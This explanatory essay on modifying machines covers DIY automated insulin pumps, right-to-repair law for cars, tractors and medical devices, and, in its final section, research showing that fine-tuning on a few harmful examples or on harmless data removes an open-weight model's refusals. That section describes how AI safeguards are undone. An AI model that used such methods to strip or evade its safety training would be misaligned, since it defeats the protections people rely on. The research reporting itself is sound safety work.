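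A legal alternative may also reduce the temptation to buy an unlocking device. On one Korean trading platform, completed sales of used Teslas that can run FSD more than tripled after Tesla extended the feature to older American-made cars. Some of those buyers might otherwise have bought an unlocking device, though there is no way to tell how many.

Action against sellers can affect many more modifications at once. Such action probably took some popular delete kits off the market, but the EPA's estimate covers the years before its main campaign, so the estimate can't show whether fewer people altered their trucks afterwards. The Autopilot Buddy is a discouraging example, because its seller put it back on sale just by describing it differently, and sellers abroad have even less reason to stop.

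There is little evidence about punishing people who write free code. Someone who sells delete tunes is a fairly clear target under the Clean Air Act, but if a volunteer gives one away, prosecutors would have to argue that writing software counts as manufacturing a part. Even a successful prosecution might not remove the code from circulation. Copyright law also restricts bypassing some software locks.

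Platforms can remove thousands of listings in a day, which no prosecutor can match. If eBay's figure of 99.9% is right, its filters have prevented far more sales than the lawsuit could have, and did so without a court finding eBay liable. But if the government's count is accurate, 343,000 devices still got through on that one website.

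## Insulin pumps automated by their users

People with type 1 diabetes who automate their own insulin pumps take most of the risk themselves, whereas a diesel truck without its filter mostly harms people other than its owner. A randomised trial has since found that automating pumps this way works.

In type 1 diabetes the pancreas can't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many patients wear a pump that delivers a steady background flow of insulin (the basal rate) and larger single doses at meals (boluses). Many also wear a continuous glucose monitor, which has a sensor just under the skin that sends a reading about every five minutes. With an ordinary pump, the patient has to check the reading, calculate the dose and enter it into the pump. Very high or very low blood sugar can be fatal, so patients often wake at night to do this.

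Open-source software can automate an insulin pump. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand shared the code of their system, OpenAPS, in 2015. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb first developed Loop, which runs on an iPhone, according to a journal abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. AndroidAPS runs the OpenAPS algorithm on an Android phone. All three send commands to the pump from outside, much as openpilot does with a car's steering. Users generally still tell the software when they eat.

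### One control cycle

LoopKit's *Automated Adjustments*, part of Loop's documentation, works through an example with these steps:

1. **Forecast.** A new sensor reading arrives. Loop predicts that the user's glucose will eventually reach 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while the target is 100.
2. **Dose.** One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so a drop of 100 requires 2 units.
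3. **Rate.** Loop spreads the 2 units over 30 minutes, which is 4 units an hour. It adds this to the user's normal basal rate of 1 unit an hour, making 5.
4. **Limit.** The user has set a maximum of 6 units an hour, so Loop can use the full 5.
5. **Command.** Loop tells the pump to run at 5 units an hour for 30 minutes.

Five minutes later, Loop repeats the calculation with the next reading. By then the pump has delivered only about a third of a unit more than usual, so one bad reading does little damage if the next is accurate. With the same settings, other forecasts would produce these rates:

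| Forecast glucose (mg/dL) | Calculated rate (units an hour) | Rate Loop sets |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 50 | −1 | 0 |

Loop also stops the basal insulin if it predicts that glucose will fall below a safety threshold at any point, even if the forecast ends high. If Loop loses contact with the pump, its last command expires within 30 minutes and the pump returns to its normal programme.

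The original OpenAPS algorithm was more cautious. It couldn't give boluses, because pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often someone can request one, so a bug that kept repeating the request could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a basal command only makes the same rate last longer. OpenAPS also capped the basal rate at the lowest of the pump's own maximum, three times the user's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. If the user in LoopKit's example were scheduled for 1 unit an hour all day, they would get at most 3 units an hour instead of 5.

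A later version of OpenAPS gives small automatic boluses, each no more than a third of the insulin it calculates the user needs. Before each one, it checks the pump's delivery history and reservoir level in case another controller has just given a dose. AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* describes fixed limits on the basal rate that depend on the type of patient, including 2 units an hour for a child and 10 for an adult. But the code is open source, so anyone able to edit it can remove these limits.

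The designers of OpenAPS argue that a user can survive even its worst malfunction by eating fast-acting carbohydrates. Users will know to eat them only if they know that their glucose is falling, and someone asleep with a faulty sensor might not.

### A security flaw that users wanted

Most early users needed an old pump because newer ones didn't accept commands from third-party software. In 2014 a few hackers realised that they could control certain discontinued Medtronic pumps through a security flaw, according to Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019). Doug Boss, an IT worker in Texas, had a new pump under warranty but met a stranger in a police-station car park to buy used ones. The old pumps usually cost about $500. Buyers had to avoid any with updated software, because the update fixed the flaw.

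On 27 June 2019, Medtronic recalled the vulnerable pumps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that a nearby attacker could make a pump deliver too much insulin or stop delivering it. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Potential Cybersecurity Risks* reported that the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Neither Medtronic nor the FDA knew of anyone harmed through the flaw. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medtronic recalls insulin pumps that can be wirelessly hacked* reported that about 4,000 patients were using the affected models. That count could easily miss people who had bought their pumps second-hand.

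Medtronic couldn't fix these pumps with an update, so it offered replacements. Medtronic (2019) also told patients not to connect third-party devices or use software that it hadn't authorised. It originally recommended the MiniMed 670G, its own automated pump, which the FDA had approved in 2016. But the 670G worked only with Medtronic's sensor and software, and some users of open-source systems had rejected it because they wanted a different sensor or more control over their glucose target.

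The recall made sense for patients who used their pumps in the ordinary way, since the flaw put them at risk and gave them no benefit. Boss did benefit from it, and he thought everyday mistakes, such as the easy one of forgetting to enter a cup of coffee, were a greater danger than an attacker, who would need to know his pump's serial number and get physically close. He may well have been right. A pump that accepted commands only from a controller the patient had chosen would have served both kinds of patient better.

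### The overdose behind the 2019 warning

Six weeks before the recall, the FDA had warned patients against using unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient using one received too much insulin. The patient needed medical attention but survived, an FDA spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning*, 2019).

The patient used an authorised glucose sensor with an unapproved monitoring system. The monitoring system used its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values (MedTech Dive) and passed them to an automated dosing system. Health Data Management's *FDA issues warning about use of diabetes management devices* reports that repeated false high readings led the dosing system to give too much insulin. Mulero (2019), in *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks*,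 thought it unclear whether the readings or the dosing software was at fault.

Either could be partly responsible. Dosing software can ignore a single implausible reading, but a series of consistent wrong readings looks like a real rise in glucose. Tighter limits on the total dose might still have reduced the harm. This is a risk of combining parts from different sources, because each may work as its author intended without anyone having tested them together.

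One reported overdose among thousands of users is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. Patients may not report an accident with a device they built themselves, particularly if they expect disapproval. JDRF, a charity that funds diabetes research, encouraged people to report problems but continued to support do-it-yourself systems. It said each person should weigh the risks and benefits.

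### Builders, publishers and sellers

In its 2019 warning, FDA accused companies of "illegally marketing" unauthorised devices and components, but it didn't threaten patients who built their own systems. It advised patients to talk to their doctors and use only reviewed products. The clearance requirement in American law applies mainly to people who put a device into commercial distribution, which a patient who assembles one for personal use doesn't do.

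The warning doesn't mention people who publish code. A volunteer who does so could use the defence that comma used after publishing openpilot, that the user makes the device. But software for dosing insulin has an obvious medical purpose even if it is free, so the FDA's apparent tolerance of OpenAPS doesn't reliably indicate what it could do if a bug in published code injured many users at once. In the EU, the product liability exemption for non-commercial open-source software might also protect the volunteer from a claim.

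It isn't always obvious whether someone is helping other patients or selling to them. Boss bought discontinued miniature computers that can run OpenAPS and passed some on to other patients in return for a small donation to another open-source project. Without the dosing software, such a computer is an ordinary electronic part. If he had installed the software, connected the computer to a pump and charged for the finished system, he would have looked much more like a manufacturer.

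An injured user would struggle to blame Medtronic, because the company had discouraged modification and the user would have chosen the pump for its flaw. If a stranger used the same flaw to attack a patient, that patient would have a much better claim.

### The CREATE trial

Most early evidence came from enthusiasts, who may have managed their diabetes unusually well anyway. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial, which tested the software on a wider group, many of whom had little or no experience with automated insulin delivery. The trial randomly assigned 44 people to an open-source system and 53 to a pump and glucose monitor without automation. The participants were 48 children aged 7 to 15 and 49 people aged 16 to 70.

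The automated group used a modified version of AndroidAPS with a DANA-i pump and a Dexcom G6 sensor. The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial:

| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source automation | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and monitor without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

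After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours and 21 minutes more in the target range each day. According to the American Diabetes Association's *New Study Shows Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery is a Safe and Effective* (2022), 60% of the automated group met a standard target of more than 70% of their time in range by the end, compared with 15% of the other group. Children and adults improved by similar amounts.

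Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) or diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that too little insulin can cause. Two people left the automated group because of connection problems. But 44 people using a system for 24 weeks gives only about 20 years of use in total. If severe hypoglycaemia occurred on average once in every seven years of use, there would be about a 5% chance of no cases in a trial of this size.

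Participants knew which treatment they had, and Lewis, the co-founder of OpenAPS, was one of the investigators, but neither fact is likely to explain a 14-point gap in sensor readings. A more important limitation is that the trial used a new pump and gave participants a study team, while many people outside it used decade-old pumps and relied on Facebook groups for help. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the algorithm than for all the ways patients have used it.

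*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop on their own or with the community's help. Over six months, the average share of time that participants' glucose was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no control group, and participants already had fairly good glucose control at the start, which left less room for improvement.

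The CREATE trial didn't compare open-source software with a commercial automated system, but indirect comparisons suggest that they perform similarly. According to an editorial published with the trial, quoted in Drug Topics' *Open source automated insulin delivery systems may lead to glycemic control improvement*, different automated systems consistently achieved about 70 to 75% time in range. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, includes a trial in 102 children under six, in which the commercial Control-IQ system increased time in range by 12.4 percentage points compared with standard care. The increase in CREATE was 14 points, but the trials had different participants and control groups, so the small difference doesn't show which system is better.

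### From Loop to Tidepool Loop

The FDA created a legal way to combine parts from different companies by reviewing three kinds of component separately. Tidepool, a diabetes non-profit, describes these as a pump that works safely with more than one controller, a controller that calculates the doses, and a glucose monitor accurate enough to base doses on. Patients could then choose their controller without needing a pump with a security flaw.

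Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would take Loop through this process. T1D Exchange reported that Tidepool's founder, Howard Look, has a daughter with type 1 diabetes, and that he and his team largely credit the do-it-yourself community for the eventual clearance. The FDA received the application on 17 December 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop just over two years later, on 23 January 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K203689*. ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023) explains that the cleared app is available only on prescription, for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over.

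Even after clearance, Tidepool needed a partner to make a commercially compatible pump, whereas hackers had exploited the old flaw without pump makers' permission. DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop* reports that Medtronic and Tidepool stopped developing a compatible pump in 2023, and that Insulet, another expected partner, concentrated on its own automated product, the Omnipod 5. Regulation settled who was responsible for the software but didn't give manufacturers much reason to open their pumps to a competitor's software.

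Tidepool's algorithm later reached patients in Sequel Med Tech's twiist pump. The pump also gained clearance for type 2 diabetes in October 2026 (Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). Work that volunteers began is now part of a commercial product with a manufacturer that regulators can find.

Commercial systems have also improved. Bellini describes early results from 24 adults suggesting that Medtronic's next algorithm may control glucose even when users don't announce their meals. If larger trials confirm this, fewer people may want to build their own system, although some could still do so because of cost or because they prefer particular devices.

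### What should a doctor do?

A doctor can't prescribe an unapproved system like an ordinary device, but refusing to discuss it won't necessarily stop a patient from using it. The Hospitalist presented the CREATE trial as reassurance for clinicians who had been uneasy about open-source systems. A commentary described in ACP's *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023) says clinicians have to be willing to learn from these patients and support them. Martin de Bock, the paediatric endocrinologist who led CREATE, called the technology safe and effective.

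An international group of clinicians and legal experts also recommended in 2022, in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*, that health professionals support people who choose these systems. This seems better than the FDA's advice to use only reviewed devices, which is simpler to follow but offers little help to someone who has already chosen an unreviewed one. Without recommending the software, a doctor can check the insulin settings, make sure the patient has a backup plan and explain what to do if the sensor fails. Fear of liability may still discourage doctors from giving detailed advice, especially about a version of the software that no trial has tested.

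### Consent and its limits

An adult who automates their own insulin pump receives the benefit and most of the risk. The alternative, managing insulin by hand, also leads to dangerous mistakes. Leniency toward personal use is therefore easier to defend for pumps than for openpilot, whose failures can injure people who never agreed to the risk. The FDA can also warn patients directly, which nobody can do for every driver who might share a road with a modified car.

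Consent is weaker when parents make the choice, because a child can't judge the software. Erica Potter used a supplier in North Africa to import a pump that American regulators haven't approved, so that she could automate insulin for her eight-year-old daughter. She then ordered another for her six-year-old. However, parents already make risky insulin decisions for young children, and CREATE found a benefit in children from the age of seven.

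Some of the risk also falls on other people. Someone whose pump delivers too much insulin while they are driving could lose consciousness and hit another car. A mistake with a manual pump could cause the same crash, so the effect of automation on this risk depends on whether it makes dangerously low blood sugar more or less frequent. CREATE found no overall increase in low blood sugar, which is encouraging for other road users, but the trial was far too small to measure crashes.

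## Repair laws and the line between fixing and changing a machine

Early users of automated insulin pumps relied on a security flaw because the manufacturer gave outsiders no other way to control the pump. Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to provide access. These laws rest on a fairly narrow claim, that an owner, or a workshop the owner chooses, should be able to get the parts, manuals, software tools and data needed to restore a product to working order, on terms similar to those the manufacturer gives its own dealers. The claim doesn't include a right to change what the product does.

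But the tools for fixing and changing are often the same. Suppose the computer that controls a car's power steering fails, and an independent garage replaces it. The garage has to do roughly the following:

1. Read the fault codes to find out what has failed.
2. Install software on the new computer.
3. Pair the new computer with the car, so that the other computers accept its messages.
4. Command the steering to move left and right, to check that it works.

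Reading fault codes is harmless, but someone with the access in step 2 could install altered software unless the computer checks its source. The command in step 4 would also steer the car on a motorway, and openpilot works by sending commands like this. A law can grant access for repair only, but a steering command looks the same whatever the sender's purpose.

### The Massachusetts vote

In November 2020, 75% of Massachusetts voters approved the Data Access Law, according to the Auto Care Association, which represents independent repair businesses. Carmakers had spent $25 million opposing it, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2023).

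The law requires standardised access to a car's on-board diagnostic system, without the need for the carmaker's authorisation. It also requires cars with telematics, a wireless link to the carmaker, to have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform". The law firm Nelson Mullins explains that owners must be able to see their car's mechanical data in a phone app and share it with an independent garage. The platform must also be able to send commands to the car.

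NHTSA objected mainly to the commands. In a letter to 22 carmakers on 13 June 2023, NHTSA (2023) warned that someone with open remote access could manipulate steering, acceleration or braking, and could attack many cars at once. Federal law forbids carmakers to sell cars they know have a safety defect, so the agency concluded that federal law overrode the Massachusetts law. It also warned carmakers against switching off telematics to avoid the state law, because that could slow emergency response to crashes and prevent wireless recall repairs.

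NHTSA's letter cites two recalls from 2015. In the larger one, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it. This is good evidence that remote attacks are possible. But the researchers got in through the manufacturer's own system, so the recall is of little help in estimating how much risk independent garages would add.

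The Auto Care Association replied that NHTSA had misread the law, which requires secure access. In August, NHTSA and Massachusetts reached a compromise. NHTSA accepted short-range wireless access because it would make attacking many vehicles at once much harder, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shifts Gears, No Longer Opposes Massachusetts' Vehicle Data Access Law* (2023). An attacker would have to be near each car. The state agreed that a short-range link such as Bluetooth could satisfy the law, in a letter attached to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Transmittal of Letter to National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2023).

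This compromise limits the scale of an attack, but it doesn't separate repair from modification, because a garage can alter a parked car over Bluetooth as easily as fix it. It also favors carmakers, which keep the long-range access that independent garages would lose, as the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2023) objected. A dealer might be able to diagnose a car that has broken down 50 miles away, while an independent mechanic would have to drive there.

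The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' lobby group, had sued within weeks of the vote. It lost in February 2025, when a federal judge found it hadn't shown that the state law obstructed federal law, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* reports that the judge read the statute narrowly. Carmakers may therefore have to give outsiders less access to their vehicles than NHTSA first feared. The Alliance said the decision would create security risks for its customers (WBUR, 2025).

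The Alliance appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. At a hearing in February 2026, one judge was "troubled" by parts of the law and the court urged mediation (Bigelow, 2026, *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*). The state refused, partly because its attorney general can't amend a statute. The court had not ruled by 24 August (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*). Maine has a similar law and lawsuit, and has given carmakers until September 2027 to provide the platform. In Congress, a House committee advanced a national repair bill in May only after removing its provisions on wireless access.

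### Software locks and copyright

An owner may break the law by bypassing a machine's software lock to repair it. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, enacted in 1998, forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about piracy, but the software in a car or tractor is copyrighted too.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on the advice of the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is likely to hinder lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years. The tenth round began in June 2026, and any exemptions it renews would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

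Since 2015, a copyright exemption has allowed people to bypass a lock on a vehicle, including a farm vehicle, when this is necessary for the diagnosis, repair or "lawful modification" of a vehicle function. Because the exemption covers both, copyright law doesn't require anyone to decide whether a job is a repair or a modification. Whether a modification is lawful depends on other laws. Bypassing a lock to change how the headlights switch on may qualify, but bypassing one to disable an emission control does not.

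The EPA opposed the exemption in July 2015 because it expected owners to rewrite engine software for more power or better fuel economy, which would increase air pollution. The Department of Transportation was worried about changes to safety systems. The Copyright Office granted the exemption anyway but delayed it for a year so that the agencies could prepare. Two months after its objection, the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, a form of tampering by the manufacturer that locked software had helped to hide. The later trade in diesel delete kits showed that the EPA was also right to worry about owners, but their tampering was already illegal under laws other than copyright.

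The first version of the exemption covered vehicle owners but not mechanics working for them, according to *Copyright Office Grants Exemption to Allow for Vehicle Modification* in SEMA News, which is published by the trade association for car-parts makers. The Copyright Office dropped that restriction in 2018. However, the exemptions, which are granted every three years, apply only to bypassing a lock. A separate part of section 1201 bans supplying tools whose main purpose is to bypass one, and the Librarian of Congress can't waive that ban. A farmer may therefore be allowed to break a tractor's lock even though nobody can legally sell the farmer a program that does it. Giving the program away is also risky, because the ban covers offering such tools to the public as well as selling them.

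In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to test whether AI systems are trustworthy. They wanted to study harmful outputs from generative AI, such as biased or sexually explicit content, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported them.

Shira Perlmutter, who ran the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the request because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies that control online platforms. If a company closes a researcher's account for persuading its hosted chatbot to give a forbidden answer, the researcher has no protection, and an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't make the company reopen the account. A Copyright Office official said the refusal was no judgement on the research itself, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright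 Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the result a partial win because the Office had clarified that these research techniques don't violate section 1201.

The same round created an exemption for accessing vehicles' operational data, including telematics, according to the law firm Finnegan. The exemption makes it legal under section 1201 to extract the data, but it doesn't require carmakers to hand it over. Massachusetts is trying to require carmakers to do so.

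### Deere's repair software

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and five states sued the tractor maker John Deere in January 2025 to impose a similar duty. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, only Deere's authorised dealers could get its full repair program, Service ADVISOR, while farmers and independent workshops could get a weaker version that couldn't reprogram the tractor's computers. A farmer whose combine failed at harvest might have to wait for a dealer. Deere argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers did them. Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument in June 2025 because Deere decided who could have the program.

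The parties settled on 8 July 2026. According to the FTC, Deere must offer owners and independent workshops the same repair resources as its dealers for ten years, on fair and reasonable terms. It must also share new tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, notes that Deere had called the lawsuit baseless, and Deere did not admit in the settlement that it broke the law.

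The National Agricultural Law Center pointed out that the settlement needed the judge's signature to take full legal effect, and the FTC still listed the case as pending in July. Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. Deere had also settled a class action by farmers, with a $99 million fund and similar promises about repair tools. Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the company as stressing that this case also ended without a finding of wrongdoing.

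The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) defines repair by the machine's factory specifications. Deere must share a function if, without it, the machine "will not operate in fully functional condition in accordance with factory specifications". Some of these functions are powerful, such as reprogramming the tractor's computers, disabling electronic locks for repair work and restarting an engine after its emission controls have shut it down.

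The order does not help a farmer who wants more horsepower than the factory specified. But resetting a lock works the same way whether or not the farmer has fixed the fault that triggered it, so some of these functions could still be misused. The order also lets Deere check users' credentials, which at least makes it possible to find out who used the tool.

### Automatic steering for old tractors

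AgOpenGPS is free, open-source software that adds automatic steering to tractors built without it, a modification that is neither repair nor misuse. The Canadian farmer Brian Tischler started the project. A satellite receiver locates the tractor to within a few centimetres, using corrections from a fixed base station. A tablet compares the tractor's position with the line the farmer wants to follow, and a small circuit board corrects the steering through a motor or a hydraulic valve. The farmer stays in the cab to watch for obstacles.

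A farmer who steers a 6-metre seed drill by eye might overlap each pass by 30 centimetres, which wastes about 5% of the work. If automatic steering cuts the overlap to 3 centimetres, the waste falls to 0.5%.

Adding self-steering to a tractor with AgOpenGPS isn't a repair, because the tractor wasn't broken. But it doesn't involve removing a guard, and an old enough tractor has no software lock to bypass. The Deere order doesn't help a farmer with a tractor from 1990, because that tractor meets its factory specifications without steering itself. On a newer tractor with locked steering, the copyright exemption would probably let the farmer bypass the lock if no other law forbids the modification, but Deere wouldn't have to make this easy.

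If AgOpenGPS steered an old tractor into a farmhand, the tractor's maker would have a strong defence, since it sold a sound machine with no automatic steering. Responsibility would fall mainly on the farmer, who chose and installed the system, and possibly on the volunteers if their code caused the swerve. This risk is easier to accept than openpilot's because tractors work slowly and mostly on private land. However, the farmhand may have had no more say in using the system than a passenger in someone else's car.

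A good law would judge modifications by what new risk they create and who is exposed to it. A law that allowed repair and treated every other change as tampering would ban AgOpenGPS without any evidence that it was dangerous.

### Servicing or remanufacturing?

The FDA needs to separate repairing a medical device from changing it, because its rules for the two are very different. It defines servicing as repairing or maintaining a device to return it to the original manufacturer's safety and performance specifications, for its original use. It defines remanufacturing as doing something to a finished device that significantly changes its performance, safety specifications or intended use.

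The distinction depends on the work, regardless of who does it. An independent workshop that remanufactures a device takes on a manufacturer's duties, such as registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting injuries. It may also need FDA clearance for the changed device. As with aircraft modifications, these rules establish who is responsible before anyone is hurt.

A copyright exemption also lets independent workshops bypass software locks to repair medical devices. Manufacturers' trade associations challenged it, and a federal appeals court upheld it on 1 September 2026 in *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The exemption covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair but doesn't mention modification. A workshop that goes beyond servicing might therefore lose the exemption, as well as becoming a manufacturer under the FDA's rules.

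Suppose the motor in a hospital infusion pump fails, and its manufacturer no longer sells the part. A workshop fits a different motor and changes one number in the software so that the pump still delivers 0.5 millilitres an hour. The original motor pushed out 2 microlitres about every 14 seconds, whereas the new one pushes out 20 microlitres every 2.4 minutes.

The average flow is exactly right, and for many drugs the change wouldn't matter. But the body clears some blood-pressure drugs within a couple of minutes, so a patient on one of these could have a surge with each dose and a drop before the next. The repair is probably remanufacturing, even though the workshop only wanted to get a broken pump working again. The workshop might not realise this, because the manufacturer may never have published a specification for how smooth the flow should be. A manufacturer that withholds such details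 makes bad repairs more likely, and can then cite those repairs as a reason to keep independent workshops out.

### Safety or service revenue?

Manufacturers argue that they can't check the competence of every garage, and that a bad repair to a car's brakes or a hospital's infusion pump can kill someone who never chose the repairer. Their best evidence is about remote access, which the Jeep recall showed can be dangerous. Each additional organisation that can send commands to a whole fleet gives attackers another target.

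Repair advocates reply that manufacturers cite safety to protect their servicing revenue. According to Paul Weiss, the FTC's complaint cited internal documents in which Deere treated its repair restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Because the case settled, no court will test that evidence at trial. In 2021 the FTC told Congress that it had found scant evidence for manufacturers' justifications for restricting repairs. NHTSA's later position on the Massachusetts law also helps the advocates. According to the Auchincloss letter, the agency said that no person or entity necessarily poses a greater cybersecurity concern than another, which makes it harder to justify giving remote access only to carmakers.

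The FDA reported to Congress in 2018 that the available evidence didn't show a widespread safety problem with independent servicing. It also said that most complaints and injury reports blaming poor servicing were actually about remanufacturing. These findings support repair advocates, but they also suggest that manufacturers are right to worry about modification.

A manufacturer may profit from restricting access and still be right that access is dangerous. A more useful test of its claim is whether its own dealers do the same work. If a dealer's mechanic can reprogram a tractor with a laptop, a trained independent mechanic with the same laptop probably adds little risk, and the manufacturer could ask for training instead of refusing access. Its case is stronger where it restricts its dealers too, or where access would reach thousands of machines at once.

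### Could secure access separate repair from modification?

Engineers can separate the two to some extent, but each method lets some modifications through:

| Method | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The machine accepts only software with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature | Installing altered software | Physical changes, such as a motor fitted to the steering wheel |
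| The machine accepts test commands only while parked | Using a repair tool to steer or brake on the road | Permanent changes made in the garage |
| Access works only at short range | Remote attacks on many machines | Any change by someone beside the machine |
| Each user logs in, and the machine keeps a record | Anonymous changes through the official tool | Changes by a known user, or by someone who avoids the tool |

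Signed software comes closest to separating repair from modification. Any garage could reinstall the genuine program, but nobody could install an altered one without defeating the signature check. However, whoever holds the signing key decides what counts as a repair. A manufacturer could block other companies' parts or stop supporting old models. If it also required signatures on steering messages, it could shut out AgOpenGPS along with openpilot.

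The Massachusetts law tries to deal with this problem. It allows an authorisation system for diagnostic access only if the system is the same for all makes and run by a body unaffiliated with any carmaker. That would stop a carmaker from using security as an excuse to exclude competitors, but nobody had set up such a body when the state began enforcing the law in June 2023. The body would also need money, good security and a way to decide which garages to trust.

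Manufacturers could also offer an unlocked mode for owners who want to modify their machines, with a permanent record of when someone switched it on and what they installed. After a crash, investigators could then tell whether the manufacturer's software or someone else's was running, which is hard to establish for the cars with comma devices. An intact record would also help a manufacturer show that it hadn't written the code that caused the harm. The record wouldn't make the modifications safe, though, and some owners would try to erase it.

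## Fine-tuning that removes an open-weight model's safeguards

A manufacturer can build a tractor that runs only signed software, but the developer of an open-weight AI model can't restrict it this way, because users download the model as a file of numbers and run it on computers they control. The developer can supply filters that check requests and answers, but users can trivially disable them (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). The main safeguard inside the file is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo.

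### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. If the collection includes virology papers and hacking manuals, the model learns a good deal about viruses and hacking, but pretraining doesn't teach it to withhold any of that information.

Developers then train the model to behave like an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also describes adversarial training, in which developers write requests designed to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse them.

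This later training changes how the model tends to respond much more than it changes the information it contains. A model trained to refuse to explain how to make a poison may still contain that information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

The mathematics of fine-tuning helps to explain why safeguards are so easy to remove. For each example, training penalises the model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the desired response. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and with an answer 1% of the time. If it is trained to answer, the penalty for that opening starts at −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and falls to about 0.01 once the model answers 99% of the time. Training therefore pushes hardest against the refusals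 that the safeguard produces. The model doesn't have to learn any chemistry, only to begin its reply differently. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research suggesting that safety training is shallow, acting mainly on the opening words.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Neural networks tend to lose old behaviour when they train on new data that doesn't exercise it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Being helpful and refusing are also in some tension, so a company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of helpful answers may teach it to help with everything.

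### Ten examples for 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured both effects in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could train through OpenAI's service, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama-2. Some training sets contained 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Others were ordinary public collections of instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful, such as Alpaca and Dolly.

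The researchers then gave each model 330 different harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst grade, before and after fine-tuning:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
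| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The models also complied with kinds of request that weren't in the training data, so they had not just memorised the ten answers.

The results for harmless data matter more for responsibility, because the person doing the training may not know that the safeguards have weakened. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original developer's safety training to survive. Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly helps. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 refusal examples mixed in, the rate after fine-tuning was 19.7%, and using 1,000 brought no further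 improvement.

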